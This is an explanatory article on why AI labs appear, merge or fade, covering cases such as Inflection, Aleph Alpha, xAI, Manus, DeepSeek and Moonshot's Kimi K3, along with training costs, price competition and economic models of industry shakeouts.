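# Why AI labs appear and disappear quickly: money, chips and government pressure

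## What counts as an AI lab, and when has one vanished?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Some labs are start-ups; others are divisions of large companies or state institutes. Dozens of organisations have started training such models since 2022, and a fair number have since stopped, merged with a rival or lost their founders to a larger company. Inflection AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, was an early case, and it is still unclear whether it counts as having vanished.

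Reid Hoffman, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in 2022. It trained its own language models and used them to build Pi, a chatbot meant to be good company as well as useful. In Fortune's *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal more to come?*, Kopytoff (2024) put its funding at $1.5 billion and its reported valuation at $4 billion. In March 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (2024) that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining Microsoft to form a new division. Almost all of Inflection's staff went too. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), published the same day, introduced a new chief executive, Sean White, and a plan to sell custom models to businesses. It also assured users that Pi would continue. It did, and in July 2026 Inflection AI (2026)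 announced an updated version of Pi and a new research arm.

So did Inflection vanish? White's answer is no. In an interview a year after the deal, Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), he insisted that "there was no acquisition": Microsoft had licensed the code and taken a copy. The company had even bought two smaller firms in the meantime. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had looked at the same deal in 2024 and come to something close to the opposite view. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, and two enterprises had ceased to be distinct. (The regulator let the deal stand anyway, because it thought Inflection too weak a competitor for the loss to matter.)

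In UK merger law, an "enterprise" is all or part of the activities of a business, regardless of which legal entity holds them, and a group of employees with the right know-how can be enough to qualify. White was referring to the company, while the CMA was referring to the people and the work they had been doing. Both were right, so "vanished" is ambiguous unless it is clear which of these is meant.

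### What a lab does and what it needs

A model of this kind is a very large neural network, and training adjusts the billions of numerical settings inside it, called weights. Fortune (2026) compares the usual method to a blindfolded hiker feeling for the way down into a valley with small steps. The training program changes the weights slightly, checks whether the model's answer came closer to the right one, and repeats this for weeks or months. The first and usually most expensive stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it gives a model a speciality or a manner, such as Pi's emotional tone.

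Inference means running the finished model to answer users. It needs chips for as long as the service lasts, so a free chatbot keeps costing its owner money after training ends. A model has open weights if its lab publishes the weights so that others can run and modify it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fine-tuning and distillation make it a little harder to define a lab, since a company can use either to release a "new model" without having pretrained anything.

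A lab needs researchers, AI chips, data, money and users. The researchers are perhaps the hardest to replace, because much of what they know is not written down. White told Tech Brew that the craft of getting a very large model to converge (settle into a good state during training) is passed from person to person in "what almost feels like alchemical texts". He added that Apple, Netflix and Amazon could not do it. That was a sales pitch, and it is doubtful at least for Amazon, which had released its own Nova models a few months earlier. The CMA, which had nothing to sell, made a milder version of the same point: the technology becomes outdated quickly without further development, so the development team is the core of any business that makes such models.

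AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, are processors built for training and running models. In 2025, White described rivals that wanted systems with 500,000 or a million of these chips. His company, Inflection, would not compete at that scale. It had spent two years building its own dataset for conversation.

Inflection seems to have lacked users. It reported millions a week in March 2024, but the CMA found that its chatbot, Pi, drew a very small share of British web visits to chatbots, and that Inflection, unlike many of its competitors, had been unable to raise or sustain its user numbers. Inflection was not in a strong position, even with $1.5 billion and a team that could build a competent model.

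### Five things that can end at different times

It helps to consider five parts of a lab separately: the legal company, the core team, the training of new general models, the released models, and independent control.

The legal company is the registered entity that signs contracts and owes debts, and Inflection's never stopped existing. The core team is the people who know how to build the models. Inflection lost nearly all of them in a week, though White hired new leaders.

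It is harder to judge whether Inflection still trains its own models. White said in 2025 that the company was still producing new models, larger than its earlier ones, but was not competing at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given date. According to the July 2026 announcement, Pi runs on "custom fine-tuned models". The announcement does not name the base models, which could be Inflection's own or another lab's open-weight models.

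Released models are the ones people already use, through a service or as published weights. Pi continued after its makers left, but a lab can also close a product and keep operating. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora about six months after launching it, The Star reported in *OpenAI kills Sora video app in pivot toward business tools* (2026). The company was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time.

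Independent control is the power to decide what to train and whom to serve without a parent company's consent. White says Inflection kept this control. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave it up in February 2026, when Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI.

If a single criterion has to decide whether a company is still a lab, it should be whether the company trains new general models, since that made it a lab in the first place. By that test, Inflection was still a lab in March 2025, though not a frontier one. It is unclear whether it is still a lab now.

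### Six kinds of ending

The common endings differ in which of the five parts they take away.

| Ending | What it removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The company, its team, its training and its services; published weights can survive | Reforged Labs, an advertising-software firm, 2026 |
| Pivot | The training of new general models | Aleph Alpha, a German lab, before its merger |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Most of the core team, which a large company hires while licensing the technology | Inflection AI, 2024 |
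| Merger | The independent control of at least one partner | Aleph Alpha and Cohere, agreed in 2026 |
| Break-up of the founding team | The founders, sometimes all but one | xAI, complete by March 2026 |
| Separation forced by a state | An owner, or a planned buyer | Manus and Meta, 2026 |

The table includes Reforged Labs for want of a better example. It sold a tool for making video ads for games and was never strictly a lab. PocketGamer.biz's *Reforged Labs shuts down* reports that it closed after three years, and that its co-founder said advances in AI had reduced the value of its product. A well-funded lab has less reason to close this way, because its researchers and technology are worth something to a larger company and its investors would presumably rather sell than get nothing.

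Aleph Alpha appears twice, and the order of events matters. People once talked about the Heidelberg company as a European answer to OpenAI. It then turned from large language models to PhariaAI, which it describes as an "operating system" for generative AI, aimed at businesses and governments. In reporting the change, The Decoder noted that models are expensive to develop and can be outdated within weeks of release. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, next stepped down as chief executive, and in April 2026 the company agreed to merge with Cohere, a Canadian lab that sells to businesses. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes this sequence.

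Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is effectively an acquisition. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reports that Cohere's shareholders will own roughly 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's 10%. The company will keep Cohere's name and chief executive, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*. Aleph Alpha had stopped being a model developer before the merger.

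The Next Web (2026) traced the departures of xAI's founders from Christian Szegedy in February 2025, through two within a day of each other in February 2026, to the last pair in late March, which left Musk as the only remaining founder. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reported that Musk presented the changes as a rebuild from the ground up. Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, recorded that a SpaceX executive was running the company by May. SpaceX's all-stock purchase had valued xAI at $250 billion, so a high valuation does not guarantee that a lab will keep its team or its independence.

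Manus differs from the other cases because the state's order restored its independence. It makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, so it is a borderline lab at best. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in December 2025. In April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal, Crellin (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Former investors then bought the company back for $2 billion, with the Chinese technology group Tencent as the largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026).

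By September the founding team was running Manus on its own again, as Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) confirmed. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) warned users that, because of the separation, the company would delete any data they had created since Meta's purchase, and gave them twelve days to back it up.

### How many labs have gone?

The most useful count so far is in *Generative AI funding* (February 2026), by the financial research firm S&P Global. The report revisited 14 start-ups, most of them model developers, that had looked like the front-runners two years earlier. Of the ten best funded at the start of 2024, three had become "shadows of their former selves", which S&P Global describes as bankrupt, hollowed out or "acqui-hired" (subject to a deal made to get their staff). Most of the others had raised no money since or had changed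 strategy once they could not keep up with the leaders. Judged by valuation, nine of the 14 had stalled and been overtaken by newer companies.

Three in ten within about two years is a lot for companies with that much money, but the group is so small that one company more or less would move the rate by ten percentage points. The three outcomes also differ under the five-part test: a bankruptcy may end the company, while an acqui-hire can leave the company in existence without its team. S&P Global does not list the three companies. In this connection it names only Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it thinks is recovering from its financial trouble. Inflection fits the description "acqui-hired" and was prominent enough to be among the ten; S&P Global (2024) had named it as one of OpenAI's rivals. But that earlier study also covered Hugging Face, which is best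 known as a site where other people publish their models, so a count of generative AI start-ups is only roughly a count of labs.

Valuation is also a weak guide. S&P Global calls it crude and notes that a stalled valuation does not mean a company is failing. Nor does a rising valuation mean that a company is doing well. The retrospective lists xAI among the newcomers that had overtaken the old leaders, although SpaceX had bought it more than three weeks before publication and its last founders apart from Musk were about to leave. It also cites Meta's purchase of Manus as a sign of consolidation among makers of agents, but two months later China ordered the purchase undone.

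A list that starts with the best-funded companies leaves out small labs. Reforged Labs had raised $3.9 million, and a games trade publication covered its closure. But a model developer of that size with no well-known product could stop work and leave little more than a dead website. More labs have therefore probably closed than a count based on large funding rounds would suggest, though nobody can tell from such data how many more.

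The other gap is that counting only dead companies misses firms that stop training models but keep their name. After its pivot, Aleph Alpha still had its founder in charge and business customers to serve, so a company register would not have shown the change. Some of the "six tigers", a group of Chinese start-ups that the press named together, made similar pivots. Adding every lab that lost its founders to a larger company would count too many, since Inflection would have been listed as gone in 2024, a year before White described the new models that his company was still training.

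## How can a new lab catch up so quickly?

Some new labs have come close to the frontier within two or three years. DeepSeek, founded in Hangzhou, China, in 2023, released a model in December 2024 that roughly matched the main chatbots of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing the same year, had the third-best model in the world on one popular index in July 2026. Neither had to work out from scratch how to build a large language model, because much of that knowledge is public and a new lab can hire, rent or copy a good part of the rest.

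### Borrowing designs and weights

Published methods are the cheapest thing a new lab can borrow. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DeepSeek's V3 model in enough detail for other labs to reuse the main ideas. V3 has 671 billion parameters (also called weights), and running it would be expensive if every calculation used all of them. DeepSeek therefore divided much of the network into small "experts" and added a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Only 37 billion parameters, under 6% of the total, are active for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts.

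DeepSeek also saved memory. To produce a new token, a language model uses numbers it has stored for every earlier token, and in a long conversation these numbers fill up the chip's memory. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention" stores a compressed version of them.

The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, whose report cites earlier designs such as Google's GShard. Moonshot has since gone further in the same direction. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch page for its largest model, K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time and uses a variant of the same attention method. DeepSeek and Moonshot each skipped the experiments that the lab before them had paid for.

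A technical report does not come with the training data, though. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and did not publish them. A new lab also can't learn much from a report about keeping thousands of chips working on one job for two months, a craft Inflection's chief executive compared to alchemy. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier saved version during the V3 run, but a newcomer working from the same report might have to.

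01.AI, founded by the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, is a good example of a lab that borrowed a design. It released its model Yi-34B in November 2023, within a year of its founding, and Yi did very well in rankings of open models. Developers then noticed that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, Meta's open-weight model, apart from two renamed components. 01.AI agreed to restore the original names and maintained that it had trained the weights itself, on its own data. The architecture is only the blueprint, and most of the expense is in the training, so the episode was perhaps more embarrassing than damning. Such borrowing was also fairly normal. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama or its architecture. But because every rival could download the same blueprint, it gave 01.AI no advantage over them.

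Starting from another lab's weights saves much more. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) allows a rough comparison of two 70-billion-parameter models. Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, took about 6 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Llama-SEA-LION, a version of Llama with further training in Southeast Asian languages, took about 76,000, or roughly one-eightieth as many. The teams used slightly different mixes of chips, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

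But fine-tuning an open-weight model works best well below the frontier. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had fine-tuned from them. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, but their advantage shrank as the models got larger. A company that only fine-tunes also depends on someone else to release the next base model, and it still has to find the hardware to run it. For example, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips.

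### Copying answers, hiring people and renting chips

A lab can train its model on a stronger model's answers, even if the stronger model's weights are secret. This is called distillation, and it replaces a lot of human-written examples and trial and error. DeepSeek did it with its own models, training V3 on reasoning from one of its R1 models. Distilling a competitor's model is more contentious, and the competitor can cut off access or hide the model's reasoning. Distillation also does little for skills that the stronger model doesn't have or doesn't display.

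Researchers who leave a leading lab bring unpublished knowledge to a new one, including which plausible ideas failed. Investors pay a great deal for this knowledge. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and had raised $2 billion by July (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B*, 2025). Departing researchers can't bring their old employer's code, data, chips or customers.

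A new lab can rent chips instead of buying them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules for China. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its report, renting that many chips would cost about $4,100 an hour, and the whole run would take 57 days. Buying them at about $30,000 each would cost over $60 million, before paying for a building or electricity. Renting lets a small company attempt a large run without first raising the money for a data centre. But the chips may not be available when the lab needs them, and some of the biggest providers, such as Microsoft and Google, train competing models.

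DeepSeek itself did not start out as a tenant.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had co-founded High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that used machine learning to trade. High-Flyer bought around 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, an unusual purchase for a hedge fund, before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022. So when High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in 2023, the new lab already had a computing cluster, engineers who knew how to run it and an owner with cash. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang as saying that "money has never been the problem for us"; his complaint was about the chip restrictions.

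V3 followed in December 2024 and got the most attention for its price. On DeepSeek's own tests, it was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had first released about half a year earlier, though it was weaker on factual questions in English.

| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
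| Later training, including fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours is credible, even without a secret second cluster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the figure with general formulas for training compute. A common rule is that a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. From there, the formulas give an estimate of about 2.5 million chip-hours.

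But $5.576 million is the price of one successful run. In the very next sentence of the report, DeepSeek warned that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see whether it matters. The sum is just hours multiplied by a hypothetical rent, so it also excludes:

- salaries
- the collection and cleaning of data
- the purchase of chips, beyond what an hourly rent would cover
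- the training of the R1 model whose reasoning went into V3
- inference, once people started using it

In the best-known outside estimate of total spending, from January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer at about $1.6 billion, plus over $900 million to operate them. The server cost alone is nearly 300 times the famous figure, but it covers much more than V3, because the same chips also served High-Flyer's trading, other models and DeepSeek's users. It also depends on an estimate of how many chips the two companies had. The cost of V3, including a fair share of the failed experiments, is somewhere between the two numbers, and only DeepSeek can say where. The larger number is the better guide to what a new lab would need to build a company like DeepSeek, while the smaller one is more relevant to a lab repeating V3 after DeepSeek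 has explained how.

R1 came out in January 2025. It was the same size as V3 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors panicked, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in value of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

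Part of the shock was how quickly last year's capability gets cheaper. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is only five months older and performs about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, and on better chips. Running models has also become cheaper. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level answers fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A late starter can therefore match an older result for much less money, but it can't save as much on a newer one, because the leading labs use the same efficiency gains and also increase their spending each year. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the growth in costs at the leading edge at two to three and a half times a year.

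### How close did Kimi K3 come?

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026, and a day later Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3, and Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In blind tests run by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Shockwave Chinese Dominate Open Frontier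 Models* (2026).

Moonshot claimed less than that, conceding on its launch page that K3 was behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Half of those 12 wins were by one point or less, and two of the 12 tests were Moonshot's own.

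The most useful evidence comes from tests that Moonshot didn't choose or run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test AI for their governments, jointly examined K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found it "significantly below" that of the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for such work. However, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

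The evaluators also gave K3 a simulated company network to break into. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models completed it six and seven times.

These are large gaps, though the comparison is a little unfair to K3. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, whereas an ordinary customer would get a more restricted version. Cyberattacks are also just one skill, and K3 may be unusually weak at it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. That makes sense if K3 learned partly from the public versions of American models, since their safeguards would have kept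 most attack techniques out of the answers. We can only infer how much Moonshot relied on distillation. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* treats copying from Claude as "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it, which seems about right, since K3 also beats Claude on some tests.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*. So K3 was roughly the model to expect from China in July 2026, and it surprised people mostly because they had not extrapolated the trend.

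Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models gives a slightly shorter delay, averaging four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a longer delay for attack skills, in line with the government tests. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which puts K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. A gap of three to seven months is very small for a lab less than four years old.

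### The newcomers of 2026

None of this has discouraged new entrants, even in China, where Meinhardt and colleagues had already counted more than a dozen organisations releasing powerful open models in 2025. The game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan are all building their own large language models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same.

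Meituan has gone furthest in size with LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In June, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model was the largest yet trained on Chinese hardware. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6 Pro in September. *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT* (Mehta, 2026) repeated the claim that it was the most capable open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, which would put it ahead of K3 two months after K3's launch.

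miHoYo has further to go. Its president, Liu Wei, told students in Shanghai that he wanted the company to be among China's top model developers within two or three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *米哈游创始人刘伟：希望在2-3年内进入国产大模型第一梯队* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site known in English as The Paper. He had earlier said that miHoYo would invest up to 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in AI over three years, and that if it failed, the company would at least have made a big firework. One small firework has already gone off: miHoYo launched an AI companion app in July and shut down its online service at the end of August.

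All three companies have an advantage over a start-up because an existing business funds their AI work and supplies users. High-Flyer likewise funded DeepSeek.

Discovery Loop, in the United States, has instead relied on its founders' reputation. Jeff Dean, for many years Google's most prominent AI engineer, started it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean wrote in the launch announcement, reproduced by Jacobs in *Radical Reads Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, that the four had worked together for between 14 and 30 years. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of its 43 staff. Alphabet, which owns Google, was among the investors.

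Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He also wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive as those he had seen elsewhere, but he did not explain how he measured this. So far, only a small group of companies has seen any results. Discovery Loop shows how quickly the right people can raise money and start experiments, but it is too early to tell whether they can also catch up.

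### Is there really no moat?

In a memo leaked in May 2023, someone at Google argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out. Woodward and Rogoyski take this to mean that nothing fundamental prevents one lab from overtaking another. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about profits, asking whether models will become a commodity if open ones stay good enough at a fraction of the cost.

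The memo was right that a leading lab can't keep a capability to itself for long, but catching up with the leader is easier than overtaking it. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, despite what DeepSeek and Moonshot achieved. Most of the shortcuts only work for a lab that is behind, because they depend on someone else having published the method, released the weights or built a stronger model to distil from. It also helps a lot to know that something can be done. OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 four months before R1 appeared, so DeepSeek could be confident that training a model to reason at length would work. A lab at the front has no such assurance and has to find out for itself which approaches fail.

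Epoch AI's comparison is between countries, but some of the leading American labs are themselves quite new. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and K3 failed to match its Fable 5 model. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, was among the labs tied for first place in Arena's ranking in December 2025, as Meinhardt and colleagues recorded. New labs can reach the top, but these two did it with experienced researchers and enormous amounts of capital, and neither could have done it by copying alone.

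A lead of a few months can also be worth a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion. They also argue that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too strong, since Meinhardt and colleagues found that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough for many purposes. But the claim fits with how customers generally behave, since those with difficult work pay extra for the best model available. K3 and GLM-5.3 are a harder test of that pattern, because Cloutier and colleagues consider them capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

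Moonshot does not price K3 like a commodity. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts R1's low price with the $15 that K3 costs per million tokens of output. Axios still found K3 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8. If buyers choose K3 for its lower price, the leaders' advantage will last only as long as they can keep producing something better. xAI's experience suggests that this is hard to do alone, since it belonged to SpaceX two months after it shared first place.

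## Why does staying in the race cost more than entering it?

A new lab can copy much of what it needs to catch up, but after that it has to develop better models itself every few months. Zhipu, the Beijing lab behind the GLM models (renamed Z.AI in 2026), released six versions of its main model in about eleven months up to August 2026, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 32 to 60. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* treats this pace as the right way to judge a lab, since leading a ranking once means little. That is probably true, but the pace is expensive, because each version had on average about two months to earn back its cost before Zhipu replaced it.

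### What a new generation costs

The most thorough estimates of training costs stop at the end of 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) covers 41 models, each among the ten trained with the most computing power at the time of its release. Because labs reuse their chips, it counts only the value the hardware lost during each training run, plus electricity. By this measure, the cost of a run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive model, at about $40 million. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost over $1 billion by 2027.

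Nobody could have entered the race with $40 million, though. Cottier and colleagues estimate that acquiring the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million. Their estimates of training cost were about twice as high on average when based on public rental prices as when based on ownership. As with DeepSeek's V3, the price of the final run also leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which bring the total computing to between 1.2 and four times that of the final run. For the four models that the study examined most closely, researchers' pay and shares made up 29% to 49% of the development cost, while energy made up only 2% to 6%.

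The dollar cost of the most expensive training runs seems to have grown a little more slowly since GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that by July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, compared with about 18 times if the old trend had continued. A tenfold rise means the cost doubled each year, and it puts the record in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But leading labs now publish very little about their largest models, so the true record may be missing from the database. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models grows fivefold each year. Spending need not rise that fast, because better chips do more calculations per dollar, but it is unlikely to have levelled off.

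To test whether followers save on experiments, Epoch AI compared the computing used in final training runs with total research computing at Zhipu and another Chinese lab, MiniMax. MiniMax devoted a relatively high share to its final runs, as a follower should, but Zhipu didn't. Epoch AI considered the result inconclusive because it had only three data points.

### How a model loses its value

In May 2024, DeepSeek began selling its V2 model for 1 yuan (14 cents) per million tokens of input. By the end of the month, China's largest technology companies had gone lower. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, charged 0.8 yuan for its main Doubao model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models by 97%, and Baidu gave away two of its smaller models. ByteDance could pay for this out of advertising revenue, whereas a start-up that matched the price had to use its investors' money. The low prices brought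 in users. Daily use of Doubao grew a thousandfold, from about 120 billion tokens in May 2024 to over 120 trillion in March 2026, according to *中国AI，集体向“钱”看？*, a column on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

American labs were cutting prices too. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, calculate that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as having no real competitor. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price only just covers the cost of supplying one more unit. For a lab, that cost is inference, so a price that only covers it leaves nothing to pay for training, however many customers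 the lab has.

Some prices rose again in 2026. Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under an earlier company name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that the company had raised the price of access to its models by 83% since the end of the year and still couldn't meet demand. ByteDance introduced paid versions of Doubao at up to 500 yuan a month. DeepSeek, however, cut the price of its V4-Pro model to a quarter of its previous level.

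These moves are easier to reconcile if one separates the newest capabilities from older ones. Zhipu could charge more because GLM had become good enough for serious programming work. But in August it released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2, another 2026 model, at a tenth of the price. Shareholders also seem to expect any advantage to be brief. Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% on July 17, when news of Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the market, even though Zhipu's own models had not gotten worse.

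### The car industry went from 272 firms to nine

Economists call a sharp fall in the number of firms after an early boom a "shakeout". *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examines four American examples: cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. The car industry is the best known. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) counts 82 new carmakers in 1907 alone. The number of firms peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler making over 80% of all cars after 1930. A lack of customers can't explain the fall, because Americans were buying far more cars than before.

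Klepper's explanation is about research, by which he means any effort to improve technology. In a slightly simplified form, a firm's profit for the year is

profit = (p − c + a·g(r)) × q − r − m

Here *p* is the price of a car, *c* is the cost of making one with methods that every firm knows, *q* is the number of cars sold and *r* is spending on research. *a·g(r)* is how much research cuts the cost of each car, and *a* is higher for firms that are better at research. The last term, *m*, is the cost of expanding. The firm pays *r* once but gets the saving on every car. An improvement that saves $10 a car is worth $10,000 to a firm that sells 1,000 cars and $1 million to one that sells 100,000, so the larger firm can afford to do much more research.

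Klepper then assumes that rivals copy every improvement for free after one period. The common cost *c* falls for everybody and the price falls too, so a firm has to keep improving just to keep its profit. Large, early firms can afford to, but newcomers eventually can't sell enough in their first year to make entry worthwhile, and weaker firms leave when bad luck pushes their costs above the price. The model goes back to Klepper's *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (1996), which emphasises the same link between a firm's size and what it gains from innovation.

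A growing market may not make room for more firms. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) gives a reason, using evidence from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Where the sunk cost is a fixed amount, such as the price of the smallest practical factory, a bigger market does support more firms. But where firms can win customers by spending more on advertising or research, they spend more as the market grows, and the extra sales fund that spending rather than more firms. Training a frontier model is like advertising in this respect. It has no fixed price, because the amount needed to reach the frontier rises as the biggest spenders spend more.

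AI fits much of this pattern. Rivals copy improvements within months, and a lab can spread the cost of one model over all its customers. TMTPost's *AI六小虎IPO大年*, a survey of AI companies' stock market plans, reports that Anthropic took in over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and made its first adjusted operating profit. In Klepper's account, firms from related industries and firms whose founders came from existing carmakers also have better odds than complete outsiders. In AI, Google would be an example of the first group and Anthropic of the second.

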